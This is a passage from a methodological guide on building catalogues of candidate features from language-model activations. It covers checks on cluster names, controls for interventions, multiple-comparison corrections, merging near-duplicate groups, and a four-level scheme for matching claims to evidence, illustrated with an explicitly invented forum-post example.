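*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) checks its names on 30 random members of each of 12 clusters, which come from a measurement other than activations. In seven clusters, more than 90% of the examples fitted the theme, and only one cluster was below 75%. Choosing members at random is a strength, but the check includes no non-members, so it cannot show whether the names are too broad. The percentages are also very uncertain, because if 27 of 30 examples fit, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%.

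The judge may also find a theme in any set of solutions, even a random one. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* checks for this by also showing its judge sets of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters. To pass the test, which had thresholds set in advance, the judge had to find at least 60% of the real clusters coherent and at most 20% of the random sets. This is a much better control than the random divisions in the same paper, because the random sets are named by the same process as the real clusters.

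Sometimes a name seems to fit a group only because of something else its members share. Okcu and colleagues tested whether certain k-means groups of reasoning sentences marked the point where a model committed to a move. A group of sentences from near the end of the reasoning could include many commitment sentences because of position alone, so they compared each commitment sentence with another sentence from a matching position. One group contained 14.0% of the commitment sentences and 5.9% of the matched ones. Position alone therefore doesn't explain the group's link to commitment, but "commitment" would still be a poor name for it because most commitment sentences were in other groups.

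### Why typical members mislead

People usually name a group from the members closest to its centroid, or a direction from the texts that score highest on it. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, 300 about wine and 700 about other drinks. If the wine texts are nearest the centroid, the 20 members an analyst reads may all be about wine, and the name "wine" would fit all 20 but only 30% of the group. The decoy test on Qwen2.5 had this weakness because the judge saw only the 20 examples closest to each centroid.

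Bolukbasi and colleagues found a related problem in BERT. For individual components of its last layer, which they call neurons, they read the ten sentences with the highest values. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Anyone using only one collection would have given the neuron a clear and convincing name, but the name would have depended on the collection.

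Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest values of a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Highest values along a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Chosen at random | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same small region, so they tend to share a subject even if the direction has no consistent meaning. Each collection of sentences also occupies a different region, so a direction's apparent meaning changed from one collection to another. The annotators knew which collection each set of sentences came from but not how the sentences had been chosen.

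This result about directions also applies to naming clusters. Any small region of BERT's activations is likely to contain similar sentences, whether or not a sparse area surrounds it. A clear theme among a group's most typical members is therefore weak evidence that the group has a real boundary. An analyst can avoid much of this problem by sampling members at random from the centre, middle and edge of the group and using only some of them to write the name. The analyst can then test the name on the remaining members and on sentences from a second collection.

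Density peaks also need not coincide with categories of content, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* points out. In that paper, a language model identified what each response compared time to, using only the text. One comparison dominated, followed by a long tail of rarer ones. This distribution matched neither the two clusters in the original claim nor the larger number found by clustering.

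### What interventions can show

To test whether a model uses a probe direction w, a researcher can move an activation h along it:

h′ = h + αw,

where α sets the size of the step. Moving it towards a group's centroid μ gives

h′ = h + α(μ − h),

so α = 0.5 moves it halfway and α = 1 replaces it with the centroid. If the output changes in a consistent way, later layers respond to that change in the activation.

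The result needs to be compared with the effects of other changes of the same length. Random directions are the usual choice, but they are easy to beat because most are nearly perpendicular to the directions that affect the output. Centroids of other groups or of random sets of inputs are harder to beat. So are differences between pairs of real activations, because they follow directions in which the activations vary.

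The researcher also needs to try several step sizes, because a small step may do nothing and a large one may push the activation so far from anything the model normally produces that the output breaks down. The researcher should therefore check that the text remains fluent and that unrelated answers stay the same. Moving in the opposite direction should reduce the property if the input already had it.

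Good scores on editing and automated naming tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found the directions the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. On a test of targeted edits, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. On automated naming, the partly random versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. The remaining parts of the partly random versions still learned from data, so these results do not show that random directions work by themselves.

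An intervention can also change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Suppose an activation has two components. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second controls the output, but it is 0 on every input. The direction (1, 1) separates the two cases perfectly. An input without the concept is at (−1, 0). If we change its value along (1, 1) to match that of an input with the concept, it moves to (0, 1). This activates the second component and changes the output, even though the model never used the concept.

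Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also covers explanations that seem correct. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how the original experiments trained and evaluated the method. The two-component example is still a good reason to check whether an edited activation resembles any the model produces naturally.

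A lack of change is also ambiguous, because a network can use a concept and still give the same output when that concept is removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a system that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. When the input is 1, setting only A or only B to 0 changes nothing, because the other still carries the signal. Someone who removed one at a time might conclude that the system uses neither. When the input is 0, however, setting either one to 1 changes the output. Networks often have backup routes like this, so researchers should try adding a concept as well as removing it.

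### Why a changed output does not confirm the name

Even a well-controlled intervention tests only the vector, so it can't establish that the group's name fits. Suppose a group of French legal documents is named "French". Its centroid also reflects the documents' legal vocabulary and formal style, so the name is incomplete even if moving an English recipe's representation towards the centroid makes the model continue in French.

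The analyst can look for a case where different names lead to different predictions. If "French" fully describes the group, moving a French recipe's representation towards the group's centroid should change very little. If the recipe starts to read like a contract, the name is incomplete. The analyst can then subtract the centroid of ordinary French texts from the centroid of the French legal texts to get a direction for what is specific to the legal texts, and test that direction separately.

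Someone who knows the group's name may think an ambiguous change fits it. A judge who doesn't know the name can compare the texts from before and after the intervention, mixed with results from control interventions, and describe the differences. If the judge calls the change "more formal" and never mentions the language, the analyst has evidence that the model responds to the centroid but also a reason to change the name.

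## Building a catalogue of candidate features

A catalogue of candidate features lists the directions and groups found in one model's activations, with the evidence for each. The procedure below combines published techniques but is not itself an established method. Researchers have tried most of these techniques separately, so it is unclear how well they work together.

1. Choose the model, the layer and the texts, and write down the clustering settings before looking at any groups.
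2. Divide the texts into three parts: one to build the probes and groups, one to choose names and thresholds, and one for the final tests. Keep all the tokens of a text in the same part.
3. Define each concept on the predefined list, label examples and train a probe for it.
4. Cluster the activations from the first part without using the labels.
5. Compare every group with every concept.
6. Merge near-duplicates and name the groups that match no concept.
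7. Test the groups and their names on the third part.
8. Record the results, including the probes that failed and the groups that nobody could name.

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) is a good example of fixing the settings first. Specht, Krey and colleagues clustered 100,000 token activations per layer in nine language models, using UMAP and then HDBSCAN with a minimum group size of 50. They took nearly all their settings from earlier work on images and kept them the same for every layer and model, so a difference between two layers can't come from tuning one more carefully than the other. HDBSCAN assigned about 65% of tokens to groups in early layers and about 40% in later ones.

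Reserving test data matters because building a catalogue involves so much selection. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) used 7,063 prompts to select features and a separate 1,755 to measure what those features did.

Abdelwahab and colleagues point out that a labelled dataset for a concept such as envy can be reused to train a probe on any model. Clustering, however, has to be run separately on each model.

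### Matching in both directions

Suppose the first part contains 50,000 forum posts, and 2,000 of them (4%) ask for medical advice. HDBSCAN finds a group of 400 posts, 360 of which ask for medical advice. Then

precision = 360 / 400 = 0.90,

recall = 360 / 2,000 = 0.18.

The share of positives in the group is 22.5 times the base rate (0.90/0.04). Almost every post in the group asks for medical advice, but most requests for medical advice are outside it, so the group covers only part of the concept, perhaps questions about doses.

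A group can also have high recall but low precision. For example, a group of 10,000 posts that contains 1,900 of the 2,000 positives has a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.19. The concept is then a small part of a broader group, which might be requests for advice of any kind.

A single score can hide this difference. For example, the F1 is 0.30 for the group of 400 and 0.32 for the group of 10,000. Choosing the group with the highest F1 is reasonable if the only aim is to find the best detector for a concept. A catalogue also has to describe how the group relates to the concept, so it should report precision and recall separately.

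The 90% rule that Dalvi and colleagues used for BERT measures only precision. Sharma and colleagues also report coverage, but they count a label as covered if at least 90% of the tokens in some group have that label, even if the group contains few of the label's tokens. Their results depended little on the threshold. At 85%, 332 of 350 groups matched a syntactic label, and at 95%, 314 did.

Labelling 50,000 posts by hand may be too expensive, so an analyst might use the probe's predictions instead. But if 2,000 of the posts contain the concept, and the probe flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest, it flags 1,800 positives and 960 negatives. About a third of the flagged posts then lack the concept, and a group that seems to match it could consist largely of false positives. Checking a random sample from each matched group by hand would reveal this.

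### When a probe or a group has no match

If a probe works on new data but no group matches its concept, the concept is readable from the representations, but this clustering did not separate it. The model may still group inputs by that concept. The analyst should check how many of the positive examples HDBSCAN labelled as noise, whether there were enough of them to form a group, and whether a stronger property, such as a particular word, determined the groups instead.

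The positives may also be spread over many groups. If five groups each have a precision of at least 0.90 and together contain 1,500 of the 2,000 medical posts, their combined recall is 0.75. The catalogue should then list the five groups separately under the broader concept. In BERT, for example, Dalvi and colleagues found separate groups for soccer players, baseball players and actors, who all share the standard label "person".

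A group that matches no concept on the list is a candidate for an emergent concept. It could also be a combination of listed concepts, such as legal texts in French, or a result of how somebody collected the texts. Comparing the group with pairs of listed concepts is an easy first check. If the group survives the other tests and someone can name it, the name can go on the predefined list, and new labelled examples can train a probe for it. (Clustering again after removing the directions of known concepts may reveal further groups.)

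Some groups will remain unnamed. Dalvi and colleagues let their annotators answer "don't know" when asked whether a group was meaningful. Naming every group would require guessing, and deleting the unnamed ones would make the clustering look more interpretable than it is.

Specht and colleagues had a related problem when they compared groups from two training stages of the same model. They used an algorithm that pairs groups one to one with the lowest total penalty, and added dummy partners with a fixed penalty so that a group with no good match could stay unmatched. Some highly ranked pairs still made little sense, such as "Name beginnings" and "Equality symbols". One-to-one matching also suits a predefined list poorly, because it would pair "medical advice" with one of its five groups and leave the other four unmatched.

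### Ten thousand comparisons

Comparing 200 groups with 50 concepts gives 10,000 pairs. If no group were related to any concept, about 100 pairs would still pass a test at the 1% level by chance.

The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each pair would need a p-value below 0.000001. This is very strict. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among those that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r for which

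p(r) ≤ q × r / M,

where M is the number of tests and q is the chosen rate. All the pairs up to that rank pass. With 10,000 pairs and q = 0.05, for example, 300 pairs can pass if the 300th smallest p-value is at most 0.0015. Guo and colleagues used this procedure to select features for each task.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the same rate by comparing each SAE feature with an artificial copy. The copy has similar correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the labels. A feature passes only if it predicts the labels better than its copy by a large enough margin. On film reviews, 129 of 512 features from a small language model passed at a target rate of 10%, so about 13 of them could be false.

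Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no information relevant to sentiment. The test doesn't support this, because a feature can fail it for lack of data or because a related feature predicts the labels equally well. Enkhbayar also chose the 512 features from 32,768 by their average activation, which would exclude many rare ones.

A match can pass a corrected test and still be too weak to be useful. Suppose 32 posts in a group of 400 ask for medical advice, where the base rate predicts 16. The chance of getting at least 32 by luck is about 1 in 5,000, yet 92% of the posts in the group don't ask for medical advice. A catalogue should therefore also require a minimum effect size. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* requires an adjusted p-value below 0.001, a difference in means of more than 0.3 standard deviations, and a minimum ratio between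 the two means. For groups, minimum values for precision and for its ratio to the base rate would serve the same purpose.

These calculations assume the items are independent. Tokens from the same text are not, so a group of 400 tokens from 20 texts provides much less evidence than a group of 400 texts.

### Merging near-duplicates

Repeated runs, neighbouring layers and different settings often produce almost the same group. The analyst can measure the overlap between two groups with Jaccard similarity, the number of members they share divided by the number in at least one of them. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the analyst merges the groups.

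Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, used a threshold of 0.90 for catalogues of four language models. They ran every token in the vocabulary through each model on its own and recorded only a sign for each component of its activation, showing whether it was above or below that component's average. For each token, they found the 60 tokens with the most similar signs and divided these neighbours into groups, using only the components whose signs differed among them. For example, the neighbours of "France" split into names for its capital and names of other countries. The method is not density-based, and it describes words without context.

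A group needed at least eight members and at least eight components in its sign pattern to enter the catalogue. The pattern also had to make the members' signs at least one bit per member more predictable than in a random group of the same size. Nalagatla and colleagues removed groups made up mostly of tokens the model had never properly learned, since such tokens cluster together only because they are untrained. They built two catalogues per model, one from the word vectors and one from a later layer. The eight catalogues ranged in size from 37,327 to 682,323 entries.

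They compared groups by their members because comparing the sign patterns gave no clear threshold. Unrelated patterns can agree on many components just because each of those components has the same sign for most tokens.

A threshold of 0.90 is very strict for small groups. The median group in the largest catalogue has 18 members. Two groups of 18 that share 17 members have a similarity of 17/19, or 0.895, so they remain separate entries. If 18 is also close to the average size, each token in that model's vocabulary of about 248,000 belongs to roughly 50 groups on average.

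Nalagatla and colleagues report an average similarity between entries of almost zero, but this is a poor measure of duplication because almost all pairs are unrelated. If every entry in the largest catalogue had 100 near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.8, the average would still be about 0.0001. Each entry's similarity to its closest neighbour would be a better measure.

In another check, sign patterns built from half of a group's members picked out the other half with an AUROC of at least 0.985, but this is close to guaranteed because the clustering had grouped those tokens for having similar signs. The comparison with untrained networks is more informative. Starting from 200 tokens, the same search found nothing in two untrained models and one meaningless group in a third.

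They also reversed the signs of a concept's components while the model was running. This lowered the model's scores for the concept's words, while reversing random components or those of another concept did not. But the effect appeared only after they reversed more than about 200 to 500 components. The median entry in each catalogue has between 18 and 181, so the result doesn't show that reversing a typical entry's components would have an effect.

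Nalagatla and colleagues acknowledge that the number of entries depends on the merging threshold, and they do not claim to have counted the model's concepts. They merged one catalogue down to 16,000 entries to compare it with an SAE. Classifiers that used the best single entry were less accurate than those that used the best single SAE feature (83.7% versus 89.1%), but classifiers that used 50 entries were about as accurate as those that used 50 SAE features.

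Merging can also join dissimilar groups through a chain of similar ones. Suppose each group in a series has 100 members and shares 95 of them with the group before. Neighbouring groups have a similarity of 95/105, or 0.905, so all of them would merge. But after ten steps, the first and last groups could share as few as 50 members, giving a similarity of 0.33. Requiring every group to overlap enough with one fixed representative prevents this.

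Another approach is to merge entries with similar meanings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a list of concepts built by clustering short text tags, not activations. Of 80,000 initial clusters, about 17,000 were too incoherent to keep. Many of the rest repeated the same ideas, so the next step linked and merged concepts with similar meanings. This works well for a list of ideas, but in a catalogue of activations it could discard a real finding, because two groups with the same description may lie in different regions of activation space. It is safer to link such entries and merge only groups that share members.

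### Four levels of evidence

The wording of an entry should match its evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims about association, claims about the effect of an intervention, and claims about what the model would have done on a particular input if an activation had been different. A probe that predicts refusals supports the wording "refusal is decodable from this layer", but not "the model represents refusal here", which readers may take as a claim about how the model works.

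Joshi and colleagues applied this distinction to 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. The exact share is uncertain. The language model that made the main judgements found a gap between wording and evidence in 53.5% of the claims, but in only 41.9% when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues stress that the gaps are a matter of wording and do not mean the findings are wrong.

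The four levels proposed below apply the same idea to groups. An entry at any level must also meet the requirements of all lower levels.

| Level | Requirement | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Found once | The group appears in one clustering | "One clustering of these posts, with these settings, contains this group" |
| 2. Stable | The group reappears in new samples and after small changes to the settings | "This group recurs at this layer for posts of this kind" |
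| 3. Description predicts unseen members | The description picks out members and excludes similar non-members in the test data | "Posts that fit this description tend to fall in this group" |
| 4. Intervention has the predicted effect | The output changes as predicted, and more than under control interventions | "On the prompts tested, moving activations towards this group has this effect" |

Even at level 4, we can't claim "this is how the model decides", because the intervention may work through a route the model doesn't normally use. We can use similar levels for a direction from a probe, starting with "decodable from this layer in this dataset".

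Interventions need their own level because evidence from activations can be a poor guide to their effects. Guo and colleagues set individual SAE features to zero and measured the change in the probability of the model's answer. Among features that had any effect, the change implied by a linear probe was in the right direction in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than random guessing, possibly because a probe that reads only the last token implies no change for features active only on earlier tokens.

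Predictions from the gradient had the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases. The gradient ∇F(h) describes how the output F responds to small changes in each component of the activation h. For a small change Δ, the predicted effect is

F(h + Δ) − F(h) ≈ Δ · ∇F(h).

Guo and colleagues tested this formula on SAE features, but it also applies to a small step towards a group's centroid, where Δ = α(μ − h). An analyst could use it to choose which of several hundred groups to test with a full intervention. The prediction becomes less reliable for large steps, so it cannot replace the intervention.

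Researchers have to write down the predicted effect before the intervention, and they may not be able to infer it from the group's name. A label can name "an activation regime rather than a causal axis", in the words of the full title of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), meaning that it can describe when a feature is active without describing what changing it does. Specht and colleagues asked a language model whether each of their groups was best explained by the current tokens or by the tokens that came next. The current tokens alone were the best explanation for 93% of the groups in a Llama model and 96% in a Qwen model, and the next tokens alone never were, so names for such groups will mostly describe inputs.

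### A complete entry

The entry below continues the example of the 400 forum posts. All of its contents are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Questions about how much of a substance to use |
| Model and activations | Layer 16 of 32, last token of each post, centred and scaled to length 1 |
| Data | 100,000 forum posts: 50,000 for building, 25,000 for naming, 25,000 for testing |
| Settings | PCA to 50 dimensions; HDBSCAN with a minimum group size of 100, min_samples of 20 and the leaf rule; all fixed in advance |
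| Size | 400 of 50,000 posts (0.8%) |
| Noise rate | 58% of all posts |
| Closest listed concept | "Asks for medical advice": precision 0.90, recall 0.18, 22.5 times the base rate |
| Typical members | "How much ibuprofen can I take in a day?" |
| Borderline members | "How much fertiliser does a lemon tree need?" |
| Description score | Fits 220 test posts, 192 of them among the group's 204 test members: precision 0.87, recall 0.94 |
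| Rival description | "Questions about doses of medicine": precision 0.92, recall 0.76 |
| Stability | Jaccard similarity of 0.74 and 0.71 with the closest group in two new samples; no matching group in news articles |
| Intervention | Prediction: answers will state an amount more often. Moving halfway to the centroid: 15% of 200 answers. No change: 12%. Centroids of other groups: 14% |
| Level | 3 |
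| Permitted wording | "At layer 16, forum posts that ask how much of a substance to use tend to fall in one recurring group" |

Reading the borderline members led to a broader description of the group. An analyst who read only typical members would have called the group "doses of medicine", which misses about a quarter of the test members. The broader description has slightly lower precision but much higher recall.

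A description score also needs a baseline. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each feature several descriptions and compares their scores with those of descriptions randomly reassigned from other features. The same control would work for groups, and using descriptions from nearby groups would make the baseline harder to beat.

The intervention failed, since the centroids of other groups had almost the same effect. The entry stays at level 3 and records the failure so that no one later assumes the group controls whether answers mention amounts. If the intervention had worked, prompts about gardening could have helped decide between the two descriptions. Under the broad description, more answers would include amounts of fertiliser, while under the narrow one, answers would start to mention medicine.

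### Why no catalogue shows that a concept is absent

A catalogue can miss a concept because the texts used to build it rarely contained that concept. Specht and colleagues acknowledge that their groups depend on their text, which came mostly from Wikipedia, and that other, equally specific concepts may not have been active often enough to be found. They also required at least 50 tokens per group, so a concept that appears in fewer than 50 of their 100,000 tokens can't form one. Using many more tokens would have taken too much computation.

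A concept missing from the catalogue may also be among the activations that HDBSCAN left out, which were more than half in the median case. It may be split between groups that nobody connected, or appear only at another layer or token. Adding a probe for the concept helps, but a linear probe can miss a concept that the activations represent nonlinearly. A concept's absence from the catalogue therefore shows only that certain methods did not find it in certain texts.

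An analyst can make that statement more informative by planting a known concept. For example, they could add 50, 100 and then 200 posts about beekeeping to the 50,000 and repeat the clustering each time. If a beekeeping group appears with 200 posts but not with 100, then an equally distinct concept with several hundred examples would probably have formed a group too. The test would provide much less evidence about concepts that the model represents more weakly than beekeeping.
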